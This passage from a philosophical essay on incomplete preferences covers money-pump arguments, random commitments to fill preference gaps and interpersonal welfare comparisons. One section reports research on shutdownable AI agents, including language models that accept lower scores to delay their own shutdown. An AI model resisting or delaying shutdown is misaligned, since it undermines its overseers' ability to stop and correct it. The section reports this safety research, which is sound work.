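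The comparison weakens the argument for Completeness but doesn't defeat it. Dollar bills are easy to compare whatever we think about gambles, whereas people already disagree about whether every pair of lives can be compared. When the direct evidence is this uncertain, it seems reasonable to give some weight to the fact that a complete ranking of lives would let us keep all three principles. Lederman accepts that this is some evidence for Completeness, but is undecided about which principle to give up if there are gaps in the ranking.

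## Can an agent with gaps be led to a sure loss?

Lederman's puzzle concerns a single choice, but a better-known argument for Completeness, the money pump, concerns a series of trades. Each trade looks acceptable to the agent, yet by the end she has paid for something she could have kept for free.

### Two trades that cost Mira a matchstick

A trader offers Mira three matchsticks for two of her marbles. On the narrower of her two sets of utilities, a marble is worth between a third of a matchstick and three. She gains from the trade if a marble is worth less than one and a half matchsticks and loses if it is worth more, so she has a gap between accepting and refusing. If she accepts, the trader then offers to sell the marbles back for four matchsticks.

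| Offer | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Three matchsticks for two marbles | She keeps A, (0, 0), and the offers end | She holds B, (3, -2), and gets the next offer |
| Two marbles for four matchsticks | She keeps B, (3, -2) | She ends with A-minus, (-1, 0) |

Mira may accept the first offer, because she does not prefer A to B. She may also accept the second, because B has four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than A-minus, and she has a gap between those two as well. If she accepts both, she ends up with her original collection minus one matchstick. If she were instead indifferent between A and B, then by Transitivity she would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second offer.

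However, the trader cannot count on a profit. Mira may also refuse the second offer, and then the trader has only exchanged some matchsticks for some marbles. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of pump non-forcing, because the agent may refuse at some step.

Cyclic preferences allow a forcing pump. Suppose someone is holding a cup of tea, and she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A trader will make her up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

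1. Pay ten cents and keep the tea.
2. Swap the tea for coffee.
3. Swap the tea for cocoa.

If she reaches the third offer, she will accept it, since she prefers cocoa to tea. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and cocoa, and she will take the coffee. So at the first offer she is choosing between tea for ten cents and coffee. She will pay as long as she would give up ten cents to have tea instead of coffee, even though she could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers.

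Reasoning from the last choice to the first is called backward induction. It doesn't settle what Mira should do about her two offers, because she may accept or refuse the second.

### Turning a possible loss into a required one

Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational anyway. His argument has two stages. The first tries to show that Mira must refuse the trader's first offer, and the second builds a forcing pump out of the caution that this requires. The first stage uses four principles:

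- **Unexploitability:** you must not knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
- **Rational Decomposition:** if a series of choices is irrational, and your beliefs and preferences are not at fault, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- **Decision-Tree Separability:** what you may choose now depends only on the options still open to you, and not on those you have passed up.
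- **Future-Choice Independence:** whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what you will in fact choose later.

Assume that Mira's preferences are not irrational. By Unexploitability, it is irrational for her to accept both offers. By Rational Decomposition, accepting one of them must then be irrational by itself. Accepting the second is not irrational, because her only options by then are B and A-minus, and she does not prefer B to A-minus, so accepting the first must be. By Future-Choice Independence, accepting the first offer is irrational even if she later refuses the second.

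The general rule is one of precaution. You must not give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of it and cannot give you anything you prefer to it. A cautious Mira refuses the first offer and loses nothing. But now suppose that the trader makes her up to four offers, again stopping as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
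| 1 | (-1, 0) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | (-2, 0) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | (3, -2) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | (2, -2) | She keeps (0, 0) |

We can again work backward:

- **Offer 4:** Mira has a gap between (2, -2) and (0, 0), so she may accept or refuse.
- **Offer 3:** If she refuses, she might end up with (2, -2), which is worse than the (3, -2) now on offer. The only other result is (0, 0), which she does not prefer to (3, -2). Precaution therefore tells her to accept.
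- **Offer 2:** Since she would accept the third offer, she is really choosing between (-2, 0) and (3, -2). The difference is five matchsticks against two marbles, and she has a gap there, so she may accept or refuse.
- **Offer 1:** If she refuses, she might end up with (-2, 0), which is worse than the (-1, 0) now on offer. The only other result is (3, -2), which she does not prefer to (-1, 0). Precaution tells her to accept.

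So Mira must give the trader a matchstick, although she could have refused all four offers and kept everything. This violates Unexploitability, and this time she has no permissible way to avoid it. Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are at fault.

### Testing the premises

The pump works against every agent with gaps only if each gap survives a small worsening of either option. Gustafsson treats surviving a worsening of at least one option as part of what "gap" means. He then assumes that a rational agent's gaps are symmetrical, so they also survive a worsening of the other option. Critics have little to gain by rejecting this assumption, because when a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, the functions still disagree after a slight enough worsening of either option.

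The argument also assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Richard Pettigrew has objected to arguments of this kind because an agent may think she is unlikely ever to meet a trader like this one. Gustafsson answers that whether you are rational should not depend on luck. That seems a good answer if we are asking what rationality requires, but not if we want to predict how well agents with gaps will do in practice.

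Rational Decomposition is harder to judge. Gustafsson defends it by asking how a requirement on a whole series of choices could guide anyone if it never ruled out a choice at any particular moment. One could reply that it guides Mira when she makes her plan. But if her plan gives her a reason to refuse the second offer when it comes, then accepting that offer is irrational, which is consistent with Rational Decomposition. We would then have to reject Decision-Tree Separability, which implies that accepting the second offer could not be irrational.

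Together, the four principles have a strange consequence. If the trader makes only the first offer, Mira may accept it. But if he adds that he will later offer to sell the marbles back for four matchsticks, she must refuse the first offer, even though she could refuse the later one. In the four-offer case, which is stranger still, Mira pays one matchstick at the first offer only because she might otherwise choose to pay two at the second.

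Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what Mira expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain that she will refuse to pay. He suggests that we are tempted to think her certainty protects her because we imagine that she would be making a mistake if she later departed from her usual way of settling such choices. If that were a mistake, the argument would be blocked, but calling it one contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

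So most of the dispute is about this principle. Gustafsson compares rejecting it to worrying about sunk costs. When Mira considers the second offer, she has already given up A, and neither choice will get it back. If she accepts both offers, he thinks she should regret the first trade, because that is when she gave up A, which she prefers to what she now has.

But when Mira made the first trade, she could still end up with B, and she did not prefer A to B. Only the second trade ensured that she would end up with something worse than what she started with, so it seems at least as reasonable to regret that one. If she refuses the second trade because she has already given up A, she is not making the usual sunk cost mistake, which is to choose something you like less because of what you have already spent. She does not like B less than A-minus, so she is using her past only to choose between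 options that her preferences don't rank.

### Never choose something worse than what you turned down

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggests a policy that uses the past in this way. An agent following it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

The policy blocks the loss in the two-offer case. When Mira accepts the first offer, she trades A for B. She prefers A to A-minus, so having turned down A, she may not choose A-minus at the second offer. She must keep B, and she does not prefer A to B. She can therefore end up with A or B, but not with A-minus.

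It also removes the reason for caution in the four-offer case. If Mira refuses the third offer, she has turned down (3, -2), so she is not allowed to accept (2, -2) at the fourth and will keep (0, 0). If she refuses the first offer, she has turned down (-1, 0), so she is not allowed to accept (-2, 0) at the second. Refusing the first offer will therefore leave her with (0, 0) or (3, -2). She prefers (0, 0) to (-1, 0) and has a gap between (3, -2) and (-1, 0), so she does not need to give up a matchstick to avoid a worse outcome.

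Gustafsson describes another pump in which caution does not help, because whichever way you go first, you may later end up with a worse version of something you could have had. Suppose Mira can go left and then choose between (-1, 0) and (3, -2), or go right and then choose between (0, 0) and (2, -2). If she goes left, she has turned down (0, 0), so under the policy she must take (3, -2). If she goes right, she has turned down (3, -2), so she must take (0, 0).

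We can prove that an agent who looks ahead can always follow the policy, at least when she knows what every choice leads to, there are finitely many results and her preferences are transitive:

1. Some result that she can reach is maximal. If we start with any result and keep moving to one she prefers, we never return to an earlier result, so we must eventually stop.
2. Let her pick a maximal result at the start and head for it at every step. It stays available until she reaches it.
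3. Everything she turns down on the way was among the results she could have reached, so she prefers none of it to the result she picked.
4. For the same reason, she never has to choose one option when she prefers another that is still open to her.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this into a general theory. The agent compares whole plans, sets aside any plan if she prefers another available one, and picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof requires only that no chain of weak preferences leads in a circle with a strict preference somewhere in it, which is a weaker condition than Transitivity. The result also holds under uncertainty. For an agent who picks the best-looking plan at each step, it needs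 the further assumption that the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do afterward. It does not need this assumption for an agent who uses a form of backward induction.

Petersen's rule compares plans and not just results, which matters when chance is involved. Suppose you turn down a dollar for a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing, and you lose. If the rule prohibited every result worse than something you had turned down, you would have broken it through bad luck. But the rule allows the flip, because the plan of taking it was not worse than the plan of taking the dollar.

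The main drawback is that two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently. Suppose Mira and a friend who shares her preferences each choose between (3, -2) and (-1, 0), but only Mira has turned down (0, 0). Mira must take (3, -2), while her friend may take either. An adviser who knew all their preferences and options would still need to ask what they had refused. Mira also has to keep track of her refusals. If she forgets that she gave up A, she may accept the second offer and lose her matchstick.

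This cost seems bearable to me in the sense that it falls only on choices her preferences leave open.

 It does not make her pick anything she likes less than another available option.

### Do the gaps fill up over time?

The policy has a second drawback over a long series of choices. Once Mira has turned down (0, 0), she will always choose (3, -2) over (-1, 0), just as she would if she preferred it. In general, the policy settles a choice between two options once she has turned down something she prefers to only one of them. Each refusal may settle more pairs. If the refusals eventually settled every pair she could face, she would act like someone with complete preferences.

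How much the policy restricts Mira depends on what she is offered, because it only rules out options that are worse than something she has refused. Suppose she has refused (0, 0) and can now choose between (8, 3) and (5, 5). Both are better than (0, 0), and she still has a gap between them, so she may take either. The policy restricts her much more if her options get worse over time.

Petersen argues that when an agent knows in advance what choices she will face, all her gaps remain. Suppose a mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, and the two lie in opposite directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could have gone to the water instead, and it has not acquired a preference for hay. Similarly, an agent may pick any of several acceptable plans, and carrying one out does not show that she had to pick it.

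Unforeseen choices are different, because she could not have planned for them. Petersen shows that if they only rearrange the results she already knew about, her choice among the acceptable ones stays open. If they bring new results, some gaps may close. But suppose we can sort all the results into groups so that she can compare any two results in the same group and no two from different groups. Then her choice always stays open among at least as many results as there are groups, because the best result in each group is never worse than anything she has turned down.

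This limit does not apply to Mira. She can compare (5, 5) with both (0, 0) and (3, -2), since it is better than either, but she can't compare those two with each other, so her options do not fall into separate groups. A weaker result of Petersen's does cover her. If she can't compare any of the available options with each other, and nothing she has come across is better than any of them, she may still choose freely.

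In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth objects that Petersen has only moved the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that favor that plan. If we care about how she behaves, it matters little that she might have picked a different one.

Petersen and Wentworth are answering different questions. To judge whether an agent with gaps is rational, we need Petersen's distinction between what she may do and what she does, because it matters that she could have chosen otherwise. Wentworth's point is more important if we want to predict or control what she does after she has started.

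### Would an agent with gaps agree to fill them?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps can often do better, according to every utility function in her set, if she commits to filling some of her gaps at random. They reject Wentworth's earlier view that such an agent need not do anything wasteful.

Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. This is like an agent with two utility functions who keeps what she has unless both functions favor a change. Leaving out the best and worst toppings, their utilities are:

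| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose (the numbers are added here) that they start with mushroom 20 percent of the time and anchovy 80 percent of the time. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they will get, they could agree to give up their vetoes:

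| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives his up, David does so with a chance of ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David would reject the second arrangement because he loses anchovy too often. The third suits both of them. The chance of ¼ keeps the total share of anchovy at 80 percent, so the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell show that some random agreement of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Mira's gaps have this form because they survive sweetening. Once no such trio is left, any remaining lack of preference works like a tie, and a single utility function can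 represent the agent.

Thornley's policy does not answer this argument. If John and David keep their vetoes, they never end up with a pizza that is worse, by their shared preferences, than one they turned down, so they avoid every sure loss. But they still miss an improvement in their prospects.

The case resembles Hare's two boxes. Whichever pizza they start with, they do not jointly prefer the outcome under the agreement to the outcome without it. But the agreement gives them better chances overall, so Stochastic Dominance requires them to prefer it, while Statewise Maximality allows them not to. An agent who would take either of Hare's boxes may also decline to fill her gaps.

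Someone who accepts Stochastic Dominance should admit that keeping both vetoes is a mistake, but her preferences can still be incomplete. If only John gives up his veto, David's expected utility is 3 and John's is 1. If both give up their vetoes, David's is 2.2 and John's is 2.6. An agent with these two utility functions has no preference between these policies, and neither is worse than any other policy she could adopt. So she still has a gap, but now between policies rather than pizzas. She will then make her later choices according to whichever policy she adopts, which brings back the disagreement between Petersen and Wentworth.

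Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they make their agreement but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else, such as a designer, sets their preferences in advance. They also need to share beliefs about which offers are coming, or there may be no probability that suits both. And they need a way to bind themselves to the agreement, since David will want his veto back if the draw goes against him.

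Thornley objects more generally to the claim, often made by people who work on AI safety, that theorems show advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. He argues that there are no such theorems. Money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, which may be false. Even a sound argument that rationality requires Completeness would not show that any actual agent will satisfy it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is better suited to predicting that agents will have complete preferences, because it is based on a benefit that might lead an agent, or whoever trains it, to fill the gaps. But it too depends on the agent having the means and foresight to make such a commitment.

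### Gaps and the shutdown of AI agents

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from a proposal for AI agents that do not resist being shut down. An agent that prefers a long run to a short one has a reason to prevent its shutdown. He suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or courses of action, that end in shutdown after the same length of time. They would have a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much better one was. If agents tend to develop preferences where they had gaps, they may come to favor longer trajectories.

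Petersen's limit is relevant here because an agent that can rank all trajectories of the same length has options that fall into separate groups. But the policy on rejected options could still make the agent act as if it preferred to shut down early. Suppose the agent has rejected a long trajectory with a score of 9 and must now choose between a long one with a score of 8 and a short one with a score of 4. The policy rules out the long one, so the agent always chooses the short one.

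*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to train agents to have these gaps. Simple agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent repeated a trajectory length, and the agent could not remember its earlier choices. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to collect coins effectively at each length.

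Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown. In one prompt, the chance of early shutdown was 60 percent, and a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late. The model could cut that chance to 30 percent, but the scores would drop to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, even though the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. Before this training, the average probability of accepting such a trade was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Afterward it was 0.30 and 0.23. However, Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so improved both scores, and all the tests were short multiple-choice questions.

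Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the gaps make agents less useful. An agent that chooses between run lengths at random will sometimes choose a shorter run even when a longer one would let it collect far more coins. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness only relative to the length the agent ends up with, and they have not yet tested how much such agents achieve overall.

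## Partial comparisons of welfare between individuals

So far, Mira and the other agents have only had to rank options for themselves. When a choice affects several people, we may also be unable to make some comparisons between one person's welfare and another's. A clinic with one dose of a drug might know how much it would help each of two patients by that patient's own standards, but be unable to tell which would gain more.

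### Levels and units

To ask who is better off is to compare levels of welfare, while to ask who would gain more is to compare units. Suppose the drug would raise Clara's welfare from 2 to 6 or Paul's from 7 to 10. The table shows what happens if we change the numbers in two ways:

| Numbers | Clara | Paul | Treat for the greater total | Treat for the higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2 → 6 | 7 → 10 | Clara | Clara |
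| Clara's raised by 10 | 12 → 16 | 7 → 10 | Clara | Paul |
| All squared | 4 → 36 | 49 → 100 | Paul | Clara |

If we add 10 to each of Clara's numbers, both gains stay the same, but who is worse off changes. Squaring all the numbers preserves the order of welfare levels but changes whose gain is larger.

Utilitarianism, which ranks options by total welfare, therefore requires comparisons of units but not levels, at least when the same people exist in every option. Maximin, which here ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person, requires only comparisons of levels. Prioritarianism requires both, because it gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The Pareto principle, that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, requires neither. But it doesn't rank the clinic's options, because each is better for one patient and worse for the other.

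Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while satisfying a few mild conditions, including that nobody is a dictator. Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that the result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare people. Being able to compare people's levels of welfare is enough to avoid the result, even if we cannot compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss.

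### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's answer

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of welfare between individuals have no scientific basis. He wrote that no one can know another's mind and that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". According to *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010), Robbins considered these comparisons purely normative but still thought normative analysis had an important role in economics. Many economists went further and relied on the Pareto principle alone.

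Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's reply that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them to our own. Pivato adds that we constantly compare different stages of our own lives. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now, or wonder whether therapy would make her happier, even though her personality and tastes differ between these stages. Such comparisons are good evidence that we can compare people who resemble each other about as much as our past and present selves do, but weaker evidence that we can compare strangers, and weaker still for minds of different kinds.

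The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we compare people by asking what we would prefer if we might find ourselves in anyone's position, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Suppose you must choose between two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Clara gets the drug | You are Clara, treated | You are Paul, untreated |
| Paul gets the drug | You are Clara, untreated | You are Paul, treated |

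If your preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, you prefer the flip in which Clara gets the drug exactly when treating Clara adds more utility on your scale than treating Paul. You therefore compare units of welfare when you rank such gambles, and levels of welfare when you rank being Clara against being Paul.

Sen objected that preferences between gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well as welfare. If Juan enjoys gambling and Sue dreads it, their utility functions may differ even though the same things are equally good for both. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, answers that we can imagine a delegate for each person who wants the same things as that person but is neutral toward risk. This separates welfare from attitudes to risk, but to use it we must already know what a risk-neutral version of Sue would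 choose.

Preferences about being other people may also have gaps. Suppose Clara is a contemplative nun and Paul a trial lawyer who thrives on conflict. You may have no preference between their lives, and still have none after we add a good dinner to one of them. Judges may disagree too, since someone who values calm will rank the two lives differently from someone who values excitement. Harsanyi's method then gives us several scales, and we need a way to use them all.

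### Sen's range of exchange rates

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that earlier writers had assumed either that welfare is fully comparable or that it is not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgments require something in between. In Sen's example, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how to convert his welfare into theirs.

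To model this, we replace the single exchange rate between two people with a set of rates. Let r be the number of units of Clara's welfare that one unit of Paul's is worth. For a change from y to x, we count gains as positive and losses as negative. Then x is at least as good as y when, for every r in the set:

Clara's change + r × Paul's change ≥ 0

Suppose the set contains every rate from 0.5 to 2. If Clara gains 5 and Paul loses 2, the sum is 5 − 1 = 4 at the lowest rate and 5 − 4 = 1 at the highest. It is positive at every rate in between, so the change makes things better. If Clara gains only 3, the sum is 2 at the lowest rate and −1 at the highest, so neither option is better. This remains true if we raise her gain to 3.5, so the two options are not equally good either, since the extra gain would then have made the change better.

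The same holds with the roles reversed. If Paul gains 5 and Clara loses 2, the sum is at least 0.5. If Paul gains 3 and Clara still loses 2, the sum ranges from -0.5 to 4.

As the set narrows, more options become comparable. In each column below, Clara gains the amount shown and Paul loses 2:

| Rates in the set | Gains 20 | Gains 5 | Gains 3 | Gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive rates | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
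| 0.25 to 4 | Better | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 0.5 to 2 | Better | Better | Gap | Gap |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | Better | Better | Better | Gap |
| Exactly 1 | Better | Better | Better | Equally good |

If we allow every positive rate, we can rank only the options that the Pareto principle ranks, while a single rate gives the complete ranking of utilitarianism. Narrowing the set of rates never reverses a comparison, because a sum that is never negative at any rate in the set is never negative at any rate in part of it. But narrowing can turn "better" into "equally good". If Clara gains 4 and Paul loses 2, the change is better on the range from 0.5 to 2, but neutral if we narrow the range to exactly 2.

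Suppose Nero gained 100 units of welfare from the burning of Rome and 100,000 other Romans lost one unit each. His gain outweighs their losses only if a unit of an ordinary Roman's welfare is worth less than a thousandth of a unit of his. We can condemn the fire as long as the set of admissible exchange rates excludes rates that extreme. Sen concludes that quite limited comparability is often enough for a decision, and Pivato gives the examples of disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

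The method is less decisive when people bargain over something that can be finely divided. Suppose Clara and Paul can reach any pair of welfare levels, a for her and b for him, with a² + b² no greater than 100. The Pareto principle rules out only wasteful divisions and leaves every point on the curve from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With rates from 0.5 to 2, the maximal options are those between about (8.9, 4.5) and (4.5, 8.9). A single rate of 1 would select about (7.1, 7.1).

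For larger groups, Sen's model uses a set of lists of weights, each with one weight per person. Ranges for separate pairs of people don't determine this set. Suppose a unit of Paul's welfare is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Clara's, and a unit of Vera's is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Paul's. If the two rates can vary independently, a unit of Vera's is worth anything from 0.25 to 4 of Clara's. If we can also compare Vera with Clara directly, we may exclude some of these combinations.

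The choice of endpoints is open to question. If no exact rate is correct, it seems odd that a rate of 2 is acceptable and 2.01 is not. Sen mentions that the model can be extended to fuzzy comparisons, but then someone who attributes apparent gaps to vagueness can say that it is merely vague which rate is correct. The calculations are the same on either view.

### When levels are only partly comparable

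Gaps in people's own preferences can also make it unclear who is worse off. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measure welfare by equivalent income, the income that a person would find exactly as good as her actual life if she had perfect health and social relations. For someone with gaps, this is a range instead of a single number. Here are some invented monthly figures:

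| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | €1,200 | €2,500 | €1,850 |
| Paul | €1,500 | €1,600 | €1,550 |
| Vera | €1,700 | €2,600 | €2,150 |

Under the most cautious rule Burone and Decancq consider, one person is better off than another only if their ranges do not overlap. Vera is then better off than Paul, but we can't compare either of them with Clara. A less cautious rule compares lower bounds with lower bounds and upper bounds with upper bounds. This also puts Vera above Clara, but Clara and Paul remain incomparable. To rank everyone, we have to choose how much weight to give each bound. Clara is worse off than Paul if the upper bound gets less than a quarter of the weight, and better off if it gets more.

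The choice of weight greatly affects who counts as worst off. In a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults, 26 percent said at some point that they could not rank their own situation against an alternative. Only 42 percent of those in the bottom tenth by the lower bound were also in the bottom tenth by the upper bound. Two-thirds of those in the bottom tenth by the lower bound had answered "Don't know", and people in this group tended to have higher incomes. A seemingly cautious policy of helping anyone who might be badly off may therefore help undecided people at the expense of those who are clearly badly off.

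Burone and Decancq prove that any measure satisfying four axioms is a weighted average of the two bounds. One of the axioms already requires a fixed trade-off between the bounds, so the result is less of a discovery than it may seem. The axioms do not determine the weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem without Completeness

Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 that does not explicitly assume any comparisons between people. Suppose that each individual and society as a whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. By the indifference condition, society's expected utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Mixing two prospects averages each person's expected utility and society's in the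 same proportions, so this dependence must be linear. If society also weakly prefers whatever everyone weakly prefers, the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop Completeness for both individuals and society, so that each has a set of utility functions. They prove that, given a technical condition, society weakly prefers whatever everyone weakly prefers exactly when every function in society's set has this form:

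θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + a constant

Here each u is one of the functions in an individual's set, and each weight θ is zero or more. As with Mira's set, society weakly prefers one option to another only when all these functions agree.

If individuals have complete preferences and only society's are incomplete, each person has a single utility function and only the weights on those functions vary. This is Sen's model, which the theorem derives without first assuming a set of exchange rates.

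The theorem also allows society to have complete preferences even when every individual's preferences are incomplete. For example, society might count a marble as worth one matchstick to Mira and prefer the trade (4, -2) on her behalf, although she has no preference about it. The Pareto condition does not rule this out, because it applies only when everyone weakly prefers one option.

We also cannot always describe society's set by listing acceptable weights and acceptable utility functions separately. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, society gives one person a weight of ¼ when it uses one of her functions and ¾ when it uses another. As with the farmer's two advisers, we have to specify which weight goes with which function. It is natural for the weight to vary with the function if a person's own preferences do not fix a common unit for her different functions.

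If we assume only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, society may even add one of a person's functions and subtract another. For Mira, it could subtract x + 3y from 3x + y, which leaves 2x − 2y. Society would then prefer her to have more matchsticks and fewer marbles, although she always wants more of both.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, add a condition that, if there are enough options, requires society to have a gap between two options whenever one person has a gap between them and everyone else is indifferent. Society can then no longer settle Mira's trade for her when nobody else is affected.

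With this condition, Independence and the usual Pareto conditions, they prove that we can represent everyone's preferences in a common space where society's value is the sum of the individuals' values. These values need not be single numbers. In Sen's example, they can be pairs, with one entry for the rate of 0.5 and one for 2. A gain of 3 for Clara is (3, 3), and a loss of 2 for Paul is (-1, -4). The total is (2, -1), which is neither at least as good as (0, 0) nor at most as good, so there is a gap. We can therefore add up welfare without an exact exchange rate. The theorem also doesn't assume continuity, so it allows some goods to be infinitely more valuable than others.

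### Exchange rates from gaps about being someone else

Pivato connects sets of exchange rates with Harsanyi's idea of being in another person's position. He starts from a single ranking of prospects for being in various physical and psychological states, which may have gaps. He then assumes that society satisfies Independence and a Pareto condition, and does not care who occupies which position. For two people, we can see how these assumptions rank policies x and y:

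1. Swapping the two people's positions under x makes no difference to society. By Independence, x is therefore exactly as good as a coin flip between x and its swapped version.
2. This flip gives each person an even chance of either position under x. The corresponding flip for y gives each person an even chance of either position under y.
3. Suppose an even chance of the positions under x is preferable to an even chance of those under y. Then both people have a better prospect under the flip for x, so by the Pareto condition, that flip is better.
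4. By Transitivity, x is better than y.

Pivato proves that, for any finite number of people, every social ranking satisfying his conditions contains all the comparisons we can derive in this way. Such a ranking may also contain others. The first step is the most open to challenge, because someone who thinks it fairer to toss a coin for the drug than to give it to Clara will deny that the flip is only as good as x.

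Now suppose that a set of utility functions represents this ranking of positions, and that Clara and Paul each have complete preferences about their own circumstances. All the functions then rank prospects for Clara in the same way, so for her they can differ only in zero point and unit. The same is true for Paul. The zero points cancel when we compare policies, but the relative size of the two units may vary from one function to another. Gaps in our preferences about being Clara or Paul therefore give a range of exchange rates between their welfare, with a lowest and a highest rate, as in Sen's model.

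*Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2013) also considers comparisons that are noisy instead of incomplete. In his earlier paper, Pivato models this case by supposing that an exact ranking of positions exists but the planner does not know it, so he treats the utility function as random. The planner's ignorance is then no reason to deny that one of the policies is at least as good as the other.

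McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that much of this holds without Independence. They too start from one ranking of individual prospects, which already includes comparisons between people. This ranking and three axioms about impartiality and the Pareto principle together determine a unique social ranking. If the ranking of individual prospects is complete, so is the social ranking. Under Danan and colleagues' theorem, the social ranking can be incomplete even if every individual's ranking is complete, because each person ranks prospects only for herself and nothing fixes the exchange rates between different people's welfare.

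Their results also bear on the choice between Independence and Negative Dominance. Given their other axioms, Independence for individual prospects is nearly equivalent to what they call Full Pareto, an extension of the Pareto principle to cases with gaps. If we let Mira violate Independence so that she can decline the Hard Game, and our ranking of prospects for individuals violates it too, we must give up either Full Pareto or one of the other axioms when we rank prospects for society.

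## A dominance argument that betterness must be complete

Lederman's puzzle about Mira needs strong assumptions about how she values gambles over a single good, and she can escape it by violating Independence. When a gamble's results go to different people, a similar conflict follows from much weaker assumptions. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (the revised version of *Share the Sugar*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use this conflict to argue that no two lives are incomparable, and that we should also doubt many supposed cases of incomparability between whole populations.

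### Better for someone and better overall

The argument uses two rankings. Personal betterness ranks lives by how good they are for the person who leads them. Impersonal betterness ranks outcomes, and prospects over outcomes, by how good they are overall. Tarsney and colleagues describe an outcome by listing who exists and what life each person leads. For example, (a, b) is the outcome in which Clara leads life a and Paul leads life b. They assume that either person could lead either life. This is an idealization, since Clara's life might include a friendship with Paul, and Paul could not lead that life.

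Let a be the life of an artist and b the life of a banker, each described so fully that there is nothing left to find out. Suppose that a and b are incomparable, and that a⁺, the artist's life with a slightly higher income, is still incomparable with b. A personal prospect gives one individual's chances of leading various lives. Besides Negative Dominance, the argument uses three principles:

- **Personal Good:** if each individual's chance of existing is the same in two prospects, and one gives some individuals a stochastically dominant personal prospect and everyone else an equally good one, it is better overall.
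- **Incomparability Transmission:** if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one individual leads, the outcomes are also incomparable.
- **Small Improvements:** if an outcome is incomparable with each of two others, we can slightly improve or slightly worsen one individual's life in it and leave it incomparable with both.

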